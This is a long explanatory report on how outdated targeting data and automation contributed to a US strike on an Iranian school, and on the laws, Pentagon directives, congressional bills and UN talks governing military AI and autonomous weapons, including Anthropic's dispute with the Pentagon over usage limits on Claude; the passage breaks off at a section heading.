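The Defense Intelligence Agency runs MIDB and is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, but the project is years late. Congressional auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and some US target data for Syria was already 10 or 20 years out of date in the mid-2010s. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, the agency addressed neither and instead referred to its analysts' thorough work.

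An error in a shared database spreads because everyone who later works on the target starts from the same entry. If that entry lists a school as part of a naval base, a missile can hit the school even though an officer measured the building's coordinates exactly and a lawyer correctly advised that a naval base is a lawful target.

CNN's sources said analysts could not update all the information before the attack began. Some staff therefore probably knew that the target list contained old data, even if they did not know which entries were wrong.

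### The dispute over AI's part

In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They blamed the analysts who build target lists for missing changes in the satellite images and for either missing public information about the school or failing to add it to the database. By their account, the compound was a deliberate target, meaning one that staff select in advance, and probably came from a list that Centcom had built up over decades. The armed forces mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets, so AI played little part in targeting a base already on file.

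In September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry spoke to Bloomberg. They too blamed outdated intelligence, but added that some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent information about a target. It is not clear why they expected this.

Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It says it is not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract promises.

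Palantir and the officials could both be right, because software can work as designed even when an officer relies on it for a check it does not perform. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the evidence than Albergotti's, who spoke in the month the full inquiry began. But Bloomberg's sources were also anonymous, and officials may find it easier to blame software and staff cuts than the commanders who approved the target.

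The site of the school was already on file as a military facility, so Maven did not discover it as a new target. Staff fed it into Maven along with other potential targets, and it "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets", the Los Angeles Times reported. That wording does not show whether an algorithm ranked the site highly or staff selected it while using Maven to sort the list. Maven probably helped move the school from a large pool of candidates into the first day's strikes, but the false label came from the database.

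Claude's role is even less certain, both in this strike and in the war as a whole. According to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026), Iran's representative told the UN Security Council on 24 November that published reports confirmed the use of Maven and Claude to identify targets on the first day of the war. He was citing press coverage, not new evidence.

None of these accounts describes anything Claude did with the Minab file. Vals AI found in a later simulation that Claude often marked this school as a target, but, as IBTimes UK noted, this did not establish that Claude contributed to the strike. If Claude did summarise the file, an accurate summary would have repeated the false entry.

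### Who could have stopped the strike?

Several people could have discovered the school, but those nearest the launch had the least information.

| Who | What could have revealed the school | What they did, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | New construction in satellite images | Noticed it and logged it in an unconnected tool |
| Staff who maintain the database | The 2019 note, newer images, public listings | Left the old entry in place |
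| Staff who built the first-day list | The age of the entry, a newer image | Put the site into Maven with its old label |
| Intelligence agencies, through target vetting | Everything they held on the site | Unclear whether anyone asked them |
| Civilian-harm specialists | A map of schools, clinics and homes | Did not review the site |
| Reviewers in the last 24 to 48 hours | A current image next to an older one | Unclear whether they compared any |
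| Lawyers and commanders | The file, and anything else they asked for | Did not stop the strike |
| Launch crew | Probably nothing, if they received only coordinates | Fired the missiles |

Reuters found the school in publicly available Iranian business listings, and Albergotti wrote that an internet search could have prevented the disaster. The reviewers in the final days could also have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new images. But they would normally have done so only after noticing something odd, and an old file with an old picture gave them little reason to look.

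Target vetting was the check best suited to catching this error, because it tests whether the description of a target is correct. The 2018 doctrine made vetting optional in order to spare the intelligence agencies work, and The Decoder says it is still optional. A former senior intelligence official said it was unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign.

Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting for this one. If it didn't, compulsory vetting for planned targets would be an obvious remedy. If it did, the vetting agencies also missed the school, and a rule requiring the same check would not have helped.

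The civilian-harm specialists might also have raised the alarm. The Biden administration built up these teams after the 2021 Kabul drone strike. They map the area around a target, assess who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. The programme had about 200 people, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Hegseth cut several of its teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all, Bloomberg's sources said.

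Centcom's team fell from ten people to one, and Newswav reported that the command restored only a handful of posts during the war. Lawmakers wrote in a letter of 8 October, published by the Office of Representative Crow (2026), that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was down to seven staff.

No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this to the cuts and to a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. As a rough illustration of the cuts' effect, if one person took 20 minutes to review each target, a team of ten could review 1,000 targets in just over four working days, but one person would need about 42. Even a full team might have missed the school if it had used the same outdated entry, and Bloomberg found it unclear whether a review would have raised doubts.

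### Would more automation have prevented it?

One reading is that the strike was a data failure. The military had noticed the changes in 2019 but had no reliable way to pass the information on. Software can compare thousands of entries with recent images and public maps. Some targeting experts want an automatic check against services such as Google Maps, which would send any mismatch to a person. Removing the AI would not solve the problem, since old data also caused trouble in Syria before Maven was in use.

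Such a check could let a small staff focus on the flagged targets. If it flagged 5% of 1,000 targets because a map showed a school or clinic there, one person could review those 50 files in about 17 hours, at 20 minutes each. But the check would miss any school missing from the maps, and someone would still need the authority and time to remove a flagged target before the attack.

The other reading is that review failed and automation made the failure worse. Before Maven, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. Ahead of the attack on Iran, Maven did much of this work in several minutes, according to people involved in the inquiry. Staff could have spent the saved hours checking the intelligence, but the order to strike quickly meant they didn't have that extra time. Staff who thought Maven would catch outdated data also had less reason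 to check it themselves, a form of automation bias.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. By his account, the shortage of reviewers began long before Hegseth's cuts, which made it worse.

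The data failure is better documented than the claim that reliance on Maven made the mistake more likely. Satellite images confirm the changes, and several news organisations separately reported the outdated record, while the evidence about Maven comes mainly from officials describing what some colleagues expected. The outdated record was the only reason to attack the building, and somebody would probably have removed the building from the list after properly checking a current image. More automation would have helped only if it had brought in the missing information, rather than processing the same record faster.

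Palantir has since added checks of this kind to Maven. According to a person familiar with the work, they "re-review underlying intelligence" for anything that would disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The person said the checks had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many, or how often the checks raise false alarms or miss errors.

The value of these checks depends on which sources they can search. A check that only compared the old entry with an old picture would have passed the Minab site, because the two were consistent. To catch the mistake, it would have needed the 2019 note, a newer image or a public listing, and it is unclear from the published description whether Maven now has access to such sources. Some staff already expected Maven to find mistakes in February, and the new function gives staff more reason to expect this. If they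 check less as a result, some of the benefit will be lost.

### The UN findings and the US response

On 17 September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It called the strike an indiscriminate attack. The experts concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, so the strike was not a stray shot at the base next door. They found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

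*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission as finding that the United States had acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". In the mission's view, US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead without adequate verification. It did not conclude that they knew they were attacking a school. The finding of recklessness still goes further than the Pentagon officials' account of accumulated mistakes. The dispute is about how much the people who approved the strike knew about the age of their data, and the best evidence on that is in the unpublished inquiry.

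The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This suggests the attack may not have been based only on an old list. Staff may have chosen the base from the list and prioritized it because of the commander, but no published account confirms that.

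The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, as unserious and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In the same report, which is not legally binding, the mission accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity for violently repressing protests, which weakens the suggestion that the experts were acting for Tehran.

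### The unpublished inquiry

Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and one of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. In public, President Trump first blamed Iran. On 4 March Hegseth said only that the department was investigating, according to Michigan Public (2026). The next day, Reuters reported that an initial internal inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, according to the July article *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

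The Pentagon then began a fuller inquiry and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, promised Congress transparency in May. The closest to an official admission so far is a statement that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the neighbouring base. On 14 July, Trump told Fox News that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

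By September the report had been almost complete for several months, according to Bloomberg's sources. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon maintained that the investigation was ongoing. The House committee's draft defence bill would require the department to send the committee the final report within 30 days of completion, but the department could avoid that deadline by never declaring the report complete.

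No public explanation came before the elections, and on 22 November 72news.ru, a Russian site summarising an article in *The Atlantic*, still listed the causes as undisclosed. Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war* reported that the Republican congressman Thomas Massie read out articles of impeachment against Hegseth that month, one of which ties the strike to the dismantling of civilian protections. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have signalled that they will investigate how the administration handled the war, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*. They could ask for records showing when anyone last opened a current image of the site, whether Centcom requested vetting, and what Maven displayed to the people who chose the site as a target.

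## What do law and military rules require of the human?

The law of armed conflict requires people who plan or order an attack to verify the target, limit the harm to civilians and stop the attack if they learn it would be unlawful. The law does not require a person to approve each strike, and neither does the US directive on autonomous weapons. The directive also does not cover most software that proposes targets. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

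### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, armed forces may direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse full of rockets passes this test, but it may fail a week later if the rockets have gone.

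The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The Protocol gives no formula for comparing the two. Software can estimate how many people are likely to die in nearby houses, but the value of destroying a launcher depends on what the commander is trying to achieve. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make such complex assessments, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

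Article 57 sets out the precautions that attackers must take. They must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected, as a hospital is
- choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible
- decide against an attack that they expect to be disproportionate
- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive
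- warn civilians in advance, unless circumstances do not permit it
- pick the target that endangers civilians least, if several offer a similar advantage.

Britain and several other states take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A missile defence crew with one minute to decide can therefore act on less information than a staff with a month to prepare. Better technology can also make the duty stricter. A headquarters that has software to compare 1,000 target files with recent maps overnight, and has the night to spare, will struggle to argue that the comparison was not feasible.

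The Protocol also requires attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. If they are unsure whether a building such as a house or school is in military use, they must presume it is not. The Protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers these rules, so no confidence score makes a target lawful.

### Which states must follow these rules?

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Russia, Ukraine, China and nearly all NATO members. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel and India did not sign. Therefore, none of the three main parties to the 2026 war with Iran had to follow the Protocol as a treaty.

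They still have to follow customary law, the practices that states accept as legally binding. The Red Cross concluded in a 2005 study that distinction, proportionality and the main precautions are all customary, and the United States accepts these principles. The details are less settled, and for years the Pentagon's law of war manual denied that customary law includes a presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 the department revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

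Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The United States carries out such reviews under its own policy. Lawyers disagree about whether targeting software counts as a means or method of warfare if it only advises people. States do not have to publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely know whether one took place or what the reviewers tested.

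### Why no rule requires a click

The Protocol assigns duties to people but doesn't prescribe how to carry them out. A commander can meet the duty to verify a target by inspecting it herself, relying on staff reports, or limiting where and when a weapon may operate. Just Security notes that the Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar emissions and attacks their source on its own. A commander who sends a Harpy over open sea, where only warships are using that type of radar, may know enough before launch to comply with the law.

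Supporters of a stricter reading rely on the duty to cancel an attack. If a drone has no radio link, nobody can cancel its attack when a school bus stops beside the target. Opponents usually reply that nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and shells have never been illegal. But a shell lands within a minute or two on a point that somebody chose, while a drone may search for an hour, and its user may not know which object it will hit, or when or where. The longer and more widely it searches, the less the user can predict about the target from what she knows at launch. The time and area of the search therefore matter more legally than whether a person triggered the final strike.

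An officer who clicks to approve a name in 20 seconds has made a formal decision, but the click doesn't prove compliance, because the duty to do everything feasible may have required much more.

The law also needs someone to answer for a mistake. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) warns of an "accountability gap", because it makes no sense to hold a weapon responsible for its actions. The gap is wider for individuals than for states, which must answer for unlawful attacks by their forces whatever software those forces used. A war crime normally requires intent, and lawyers disagree about when recklessness is enough, so a commander who honestly relied on faulty software may have committed no crime. The UN mission's finding on Minab rested on recklessness for this reason.

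### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The current US directive on autonomy in weapon systems dates from January 2023. Its central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate". US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates.

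The technical requirements are more specific. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or prompt the operator for further input.

A weapon that can select its own targets normally needs approval from senior officials twice, before development begins and again before it reaches troops. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research must also agree before development, and the under secretary for acquisition must agree before the weapon reaches troops. A substantial later change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment can require a new approval.

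Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review, although the human judgment standard still applies to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire at objects such as missiles, not people
- supervised systems that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels in a similar way
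- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review.

So the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it normally requires senior officials to examine them first. Just Security interprets it to mean that the military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and knows of no report of one in use. But the Pentagon has never said so directly, and officials could approve such a weapon without changing the directive.

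### Where the directive stops

The directive excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines and any system that is not a weapon. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lists functions such as identifying potential targets, drawing an operator's attention to them and ranking them. The directive applies if a missile launcher's own computer ranks targets, but it appears not to apply if the Maven Smart System ranks the same targets on a screen at headquarters, even though Maven may influence far more strikes.

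The law of armed conflict covers any attack that results from using decision-support software, and in the ethical principles for AI that it adopted in 2020, the Pentagon told its staff to use appropriate judgment and care with all AI. But software that only advises does not need the two senior approvals or have to pass the directive's tests against an adaptive enemy.

Just Security argues that the directive needs an update, not an overhaul, and that its definitions have two main weaknesses. The first is that they don't limit how broad a "specific target group" may be. The directive's examples are narrow, but if an officer could select "any armoured vehicle", the weapon would make nearly all the choices and still be classed as semi-autonomous. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, an attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, shows how close semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons have become. Operators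 selected the target groups on their screens, but the drones could prioritise targets and complete their attacks after losing the radio signal.

The second weakness is that the definitions are written as if autonomy sits inside a single weapon. Companies such as Scale AI now promote "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. One agent could find a target, another could choose a drone, and the drone could steer itself to given coordinates. Together, these parts might do everything an autonomous weapon does, even though none of them is clearly one.

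One argument for leaving the wording loose is that a precise definition of "appropriate" that suits an air defence battery could be reckless for a drone over a city. Another is that suppliers would design weapons to fall just outside any precise category. These arguments explain why the Pentagon has no single rule for all weapons better than they explain why it publishes no examples of what it considers inappropriate.

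President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June, but the Pentagon did not appear to have published it by early December. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 warns that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems" and that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, NDTV reported. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide any.

### The Kelly amendment

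Because the human judgment standard is only department policy, a secretary can rewrite or drop it. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former navy combat pilot, has tried to put it into law. On 4 June 2026 he introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill on human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee then included similar language in its defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which it approved by 18 votes to 9.

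*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the provision as Kelly's. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026), most of the language came from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial portions of Kelly's added.

The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and made it more specific. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. The system must record its target selections and the logic behind them. The department would also have to log failures and near misses, and its independent testing office would have to check that systems work under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

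O'Shaughnessy and Oyer say the amendment would block the removal of people from the kill chain. Their claim goes further than the provisions the Arms Control Association describes, which seem to allow a human on the loop, meaning an operator who watches a system and can stop it. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology. In practice, the amendment would stop a secretary from abolishing the standard with a memo and give investigators records to examine after a bad strike.

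The bill has stalled for unrelated reasons. Democrats blocked debate on it in July, when a motion to begin got 50 votes to 46 but needed 60. Their leader cited the war with Iran and the bill's cost, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Kelly had voted against the whole bill in committee for similar reasons. The House version, passed on 22 July, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents.

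The amendment was not law in late November. Negotiators from the two committees were still working on a joint text, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported. The bill expires if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027. Expiry might only delay the human judgment provisions. Reed, who co-wrote much of the language, is in line to chair the Senate committee once Democrats take over, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a defence policy briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

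### Project Agincourt

While Congress debated limits, the Pentagon began to reorganise around autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The same day he signed a memo setting up Project Agincourt, which is to prepare the command by 1 October 2027.

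A small office under Owen West, who also directs the Defense Innovation Unit, runs the project. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the office must write the plan for the command, recommend how to divide money between the services, and design a faster way to buy and test autonomous systems. The services would still do most of the buying. The army issued its own orders a day later and wants autonomous artillery and combat vehicles, among other systems, in use by fiscal year 2028.

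Two months after the announcement, a further memo set near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The department plans to name a leader for the president to nominate by early January, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

The president can create the command without a new law, but the Senate must confirm its four-star commander. Congress may also have to legislate before the command gets the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants. The Senate committee's bill would authorise a similar command with weaker buying powers, but the House bill would not.

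None of the tasks Greenberg Traurig lists changes who must approve an attack, so Directive 3000.09 would apply to the new command's weapons as it does to others. The more practical risk is that the office influences both testing priorities and the speed of fielding, and Hegseth will probably judge it by the number of systems that reach troops.

### Nuclear weapons

The rules on nuclear weapons come closest to requiring a human act. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration had gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as to executing it.

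At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement to that effect, but it is only one sentence long and doesn't define control or provide a way to check compliance.

The Senate's 2027 defence bill would turn policy into a legal ban on using AI and autonomous technology for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

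A rule that a human must make the launch decision also doesn't cover the information used to make it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If AI had filtered the evidence and a president had launched because he believed it, a human would still have made the decision, as the rule requires.

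The UN General Assembly addressed this wider problem in December 2025. It voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those that voted against. The United States, Britain and France may have objected to the resolution's wider scope, and their votes do not necessarily show that they want to automate a launch, because they had promised in 2022 to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

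### Who wants a treaty?

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They disagree mainly over whether new rules should be legally binding.

| Party | New binding rules? | Where it draws the line |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | Yes | Ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people; restrict the rest |
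| Brazil, Austria and other treaty supporters | Yes | Ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others |
| United States | Opposed | Existing law, with appropriate levels of human judgment |
| Russia | Opposed | Existing law is sufficient |
| China | Yes in principle | Ban only a narrowly defined type |
| India | Considers them premature | Existing law, with discussion continuing under the convention |

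The Red Cross would allow an autonomous weapon that attacks radars or incoming missiles within strict limits, but not one that searches for soldiers. It argues that a sensor can't reliably tell a fighter from a civilian or a fighter trying to surrender.

China's position is further from the treaty supporters' than it sounds. In a 2022 paper it proposed to ban only weapons with all five of these features: they are lethal, run without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped, strike indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon that nobody could stop, so the ban would rule out very little.

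The United States and Russia both say existing law is enough, but the United States also has a domestic review process that it has encouraged other countries to copy. India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It has argued that binding rules would be premature and that the convention is the right place for the discussion.

### What happened in Geneva

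The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, after more had been agreed in advance than in earlier years. A group of government experts had agreed on elements for a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding. Seven countries (Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a treaty. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* from Khaama Press.

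The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Russian objections over procedure forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings early in the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Delegates reached a compromise early on 21 November. The experts will have two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

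Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both assessments are fair, since the states at least agreed to draft something, but in 2028 they can still use the same consensus rule to refuse a binding text.

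Treaty supporters have larger numbers at the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's texts in December. Supporters could try to negotiate a treaty in the Assembly, or among themselves, as states did with landmines in 1997. They would probably get stronger rules, but the countries building the most advanced autonomous weapons could stay out.

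Negotiators in Geneva were also dealing only with weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so a target list drawn up by software and approved by an officer falls outside their mandate. The UN General Assembly has a separate process on military AI in general, which it voted to continue in 2025 by 167 to 5, with the United States and Russia among those against. That process has so far produced reports and informal talks but no draft rules.

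### One commander and 50 targets

Suppose that at noon, software gives a commander a list of 50 buildings to bomb. Her aircraft are due to leave at one o'clock, so she has an average of 72 seconds for each building. The aircraft will carry bombs that fly to fixed coordinates. She can remove any building from the list, but she doesn't know that five of them are not military.

Directive 3000.09 covers the guided bombs, and a person has selected each of their targets. It does not cover the software that made the list, so she can approve all 50 targets without breaching the directive.

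If the standard of appropriate human judgment did apply to the list, what it required of her would depend on the circumstances. Seventy-two seconds might be enough for 50 radar sites that her staff had watched for weeks, because she would mainly be confirming their work. She should do more for 50 apartment buildings that the software had flagged that morning. But the standard does not specify how much more, so an officer who approved the buildings as targets and a lawyer who objected could both claim to be applying it.

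Meaningful human control requires that the commander understand each attack and be able to direct it. She can direct all 50, but she doesn't really understand why each apartment building is a target, so her approval of those strikes would fail the test. The radar sites are harder to judge because her staff are the ones who understand them. If control has to rest with one person, probably no commander of a large air campaign has ever had it. A workable standard has to count the staff's checks, and it must also take into account who did them, what evidence they used, and whether doubts reached the commander.

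| Standard | 50 radar sites watched for weeks | 50 apartment buildings flagged that morning |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 as written | Met | Met |
| Appropriate human judgment, if applied to the list | Probably met | Unclear |
| Meaningful human control | Met, if the staff's checks count | Not met |
| Duty to do everything feasible to verify | Probably met | Probably breached, if the strikes can wait |

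The existing legal duty to verify targets is clearer here than either standard. The apartment buildings will not move, and the one o'clock attack time comes only from the flight schedule. Checking all 50 at 20 minutes each would take 1,000 minutes, or three hours and 20 minutes for five reviewers working at once. If she has five qualified people and no urgent reason to attack at one, waiting until 3:20 is feasible. If the buildings held launchers about to fire, she would have a much better case for going ahead with fewer checks.

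The duty to verify is harder to enforce than to apply. An investigator would need to know how long the commander spent on the list, who was available to help and why the attack could not wait. The record-keeping provision in the Senate bill would help only in part. It covers the system's target selections and logic, but the investigator would also need a record of what the commander and her staff checked.

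## May a supplier limit how its model is used in war?

Anthropic sold Claude to the US military on condition that nobody used it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop both conditions and excluded it from defence contracts when it refused. One federal court has ruled the exclusion unlawful, while another has upheld it under a different law. Neither court had to decide whether the limits were wise. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits on classified networks.

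### What Anthropic allowed and what it refused

The fullest public record of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. That July, it signed a two-year contract with Anthropic.

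Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. They always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". When the two sides renegotiated, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

The limit on autonomous warfare still allowed a headquarters to use Claude to summarise intelligence, compare targets or draft plans, provided that people decided what to attack. Central Command's reported use of Claude inside Maven during the war with Iran was therefore compatible with the limit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February 2026 that the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

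Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). These bans are much wider than the two limits in the court record, which include neither. He may have meant the commercial terms, or restrictions that Anthropic had already agreed to drop. A ban on battlefield management could cover much of what Maven does.

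### The demand for any lawful use

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made this demand general policy by ordering that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

Under such a clause, the supplier gives up its own limits on the model's use, and only the law and the department's rules remain. Those rules, which include Directive 3000.09, do not ban autonomous weapons.

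Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from early December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

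Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits. That law lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

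On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

### The designation and the removal order

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that depended on it, such as the Department of War, six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised this wider ban. The war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's announcement, while US forces were still using Claude.

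Officials prepared the formal justification afterwards. In a four-page memo of 2 March, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, dates that order to 6 March.

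Hegseth had relied on two laws that define supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may do something similar. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March.

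| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the Section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, but agreed to hear the case quickly |
| 27 August | District court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims and made the relief permanent |
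| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one |

### Why the courts disagreed

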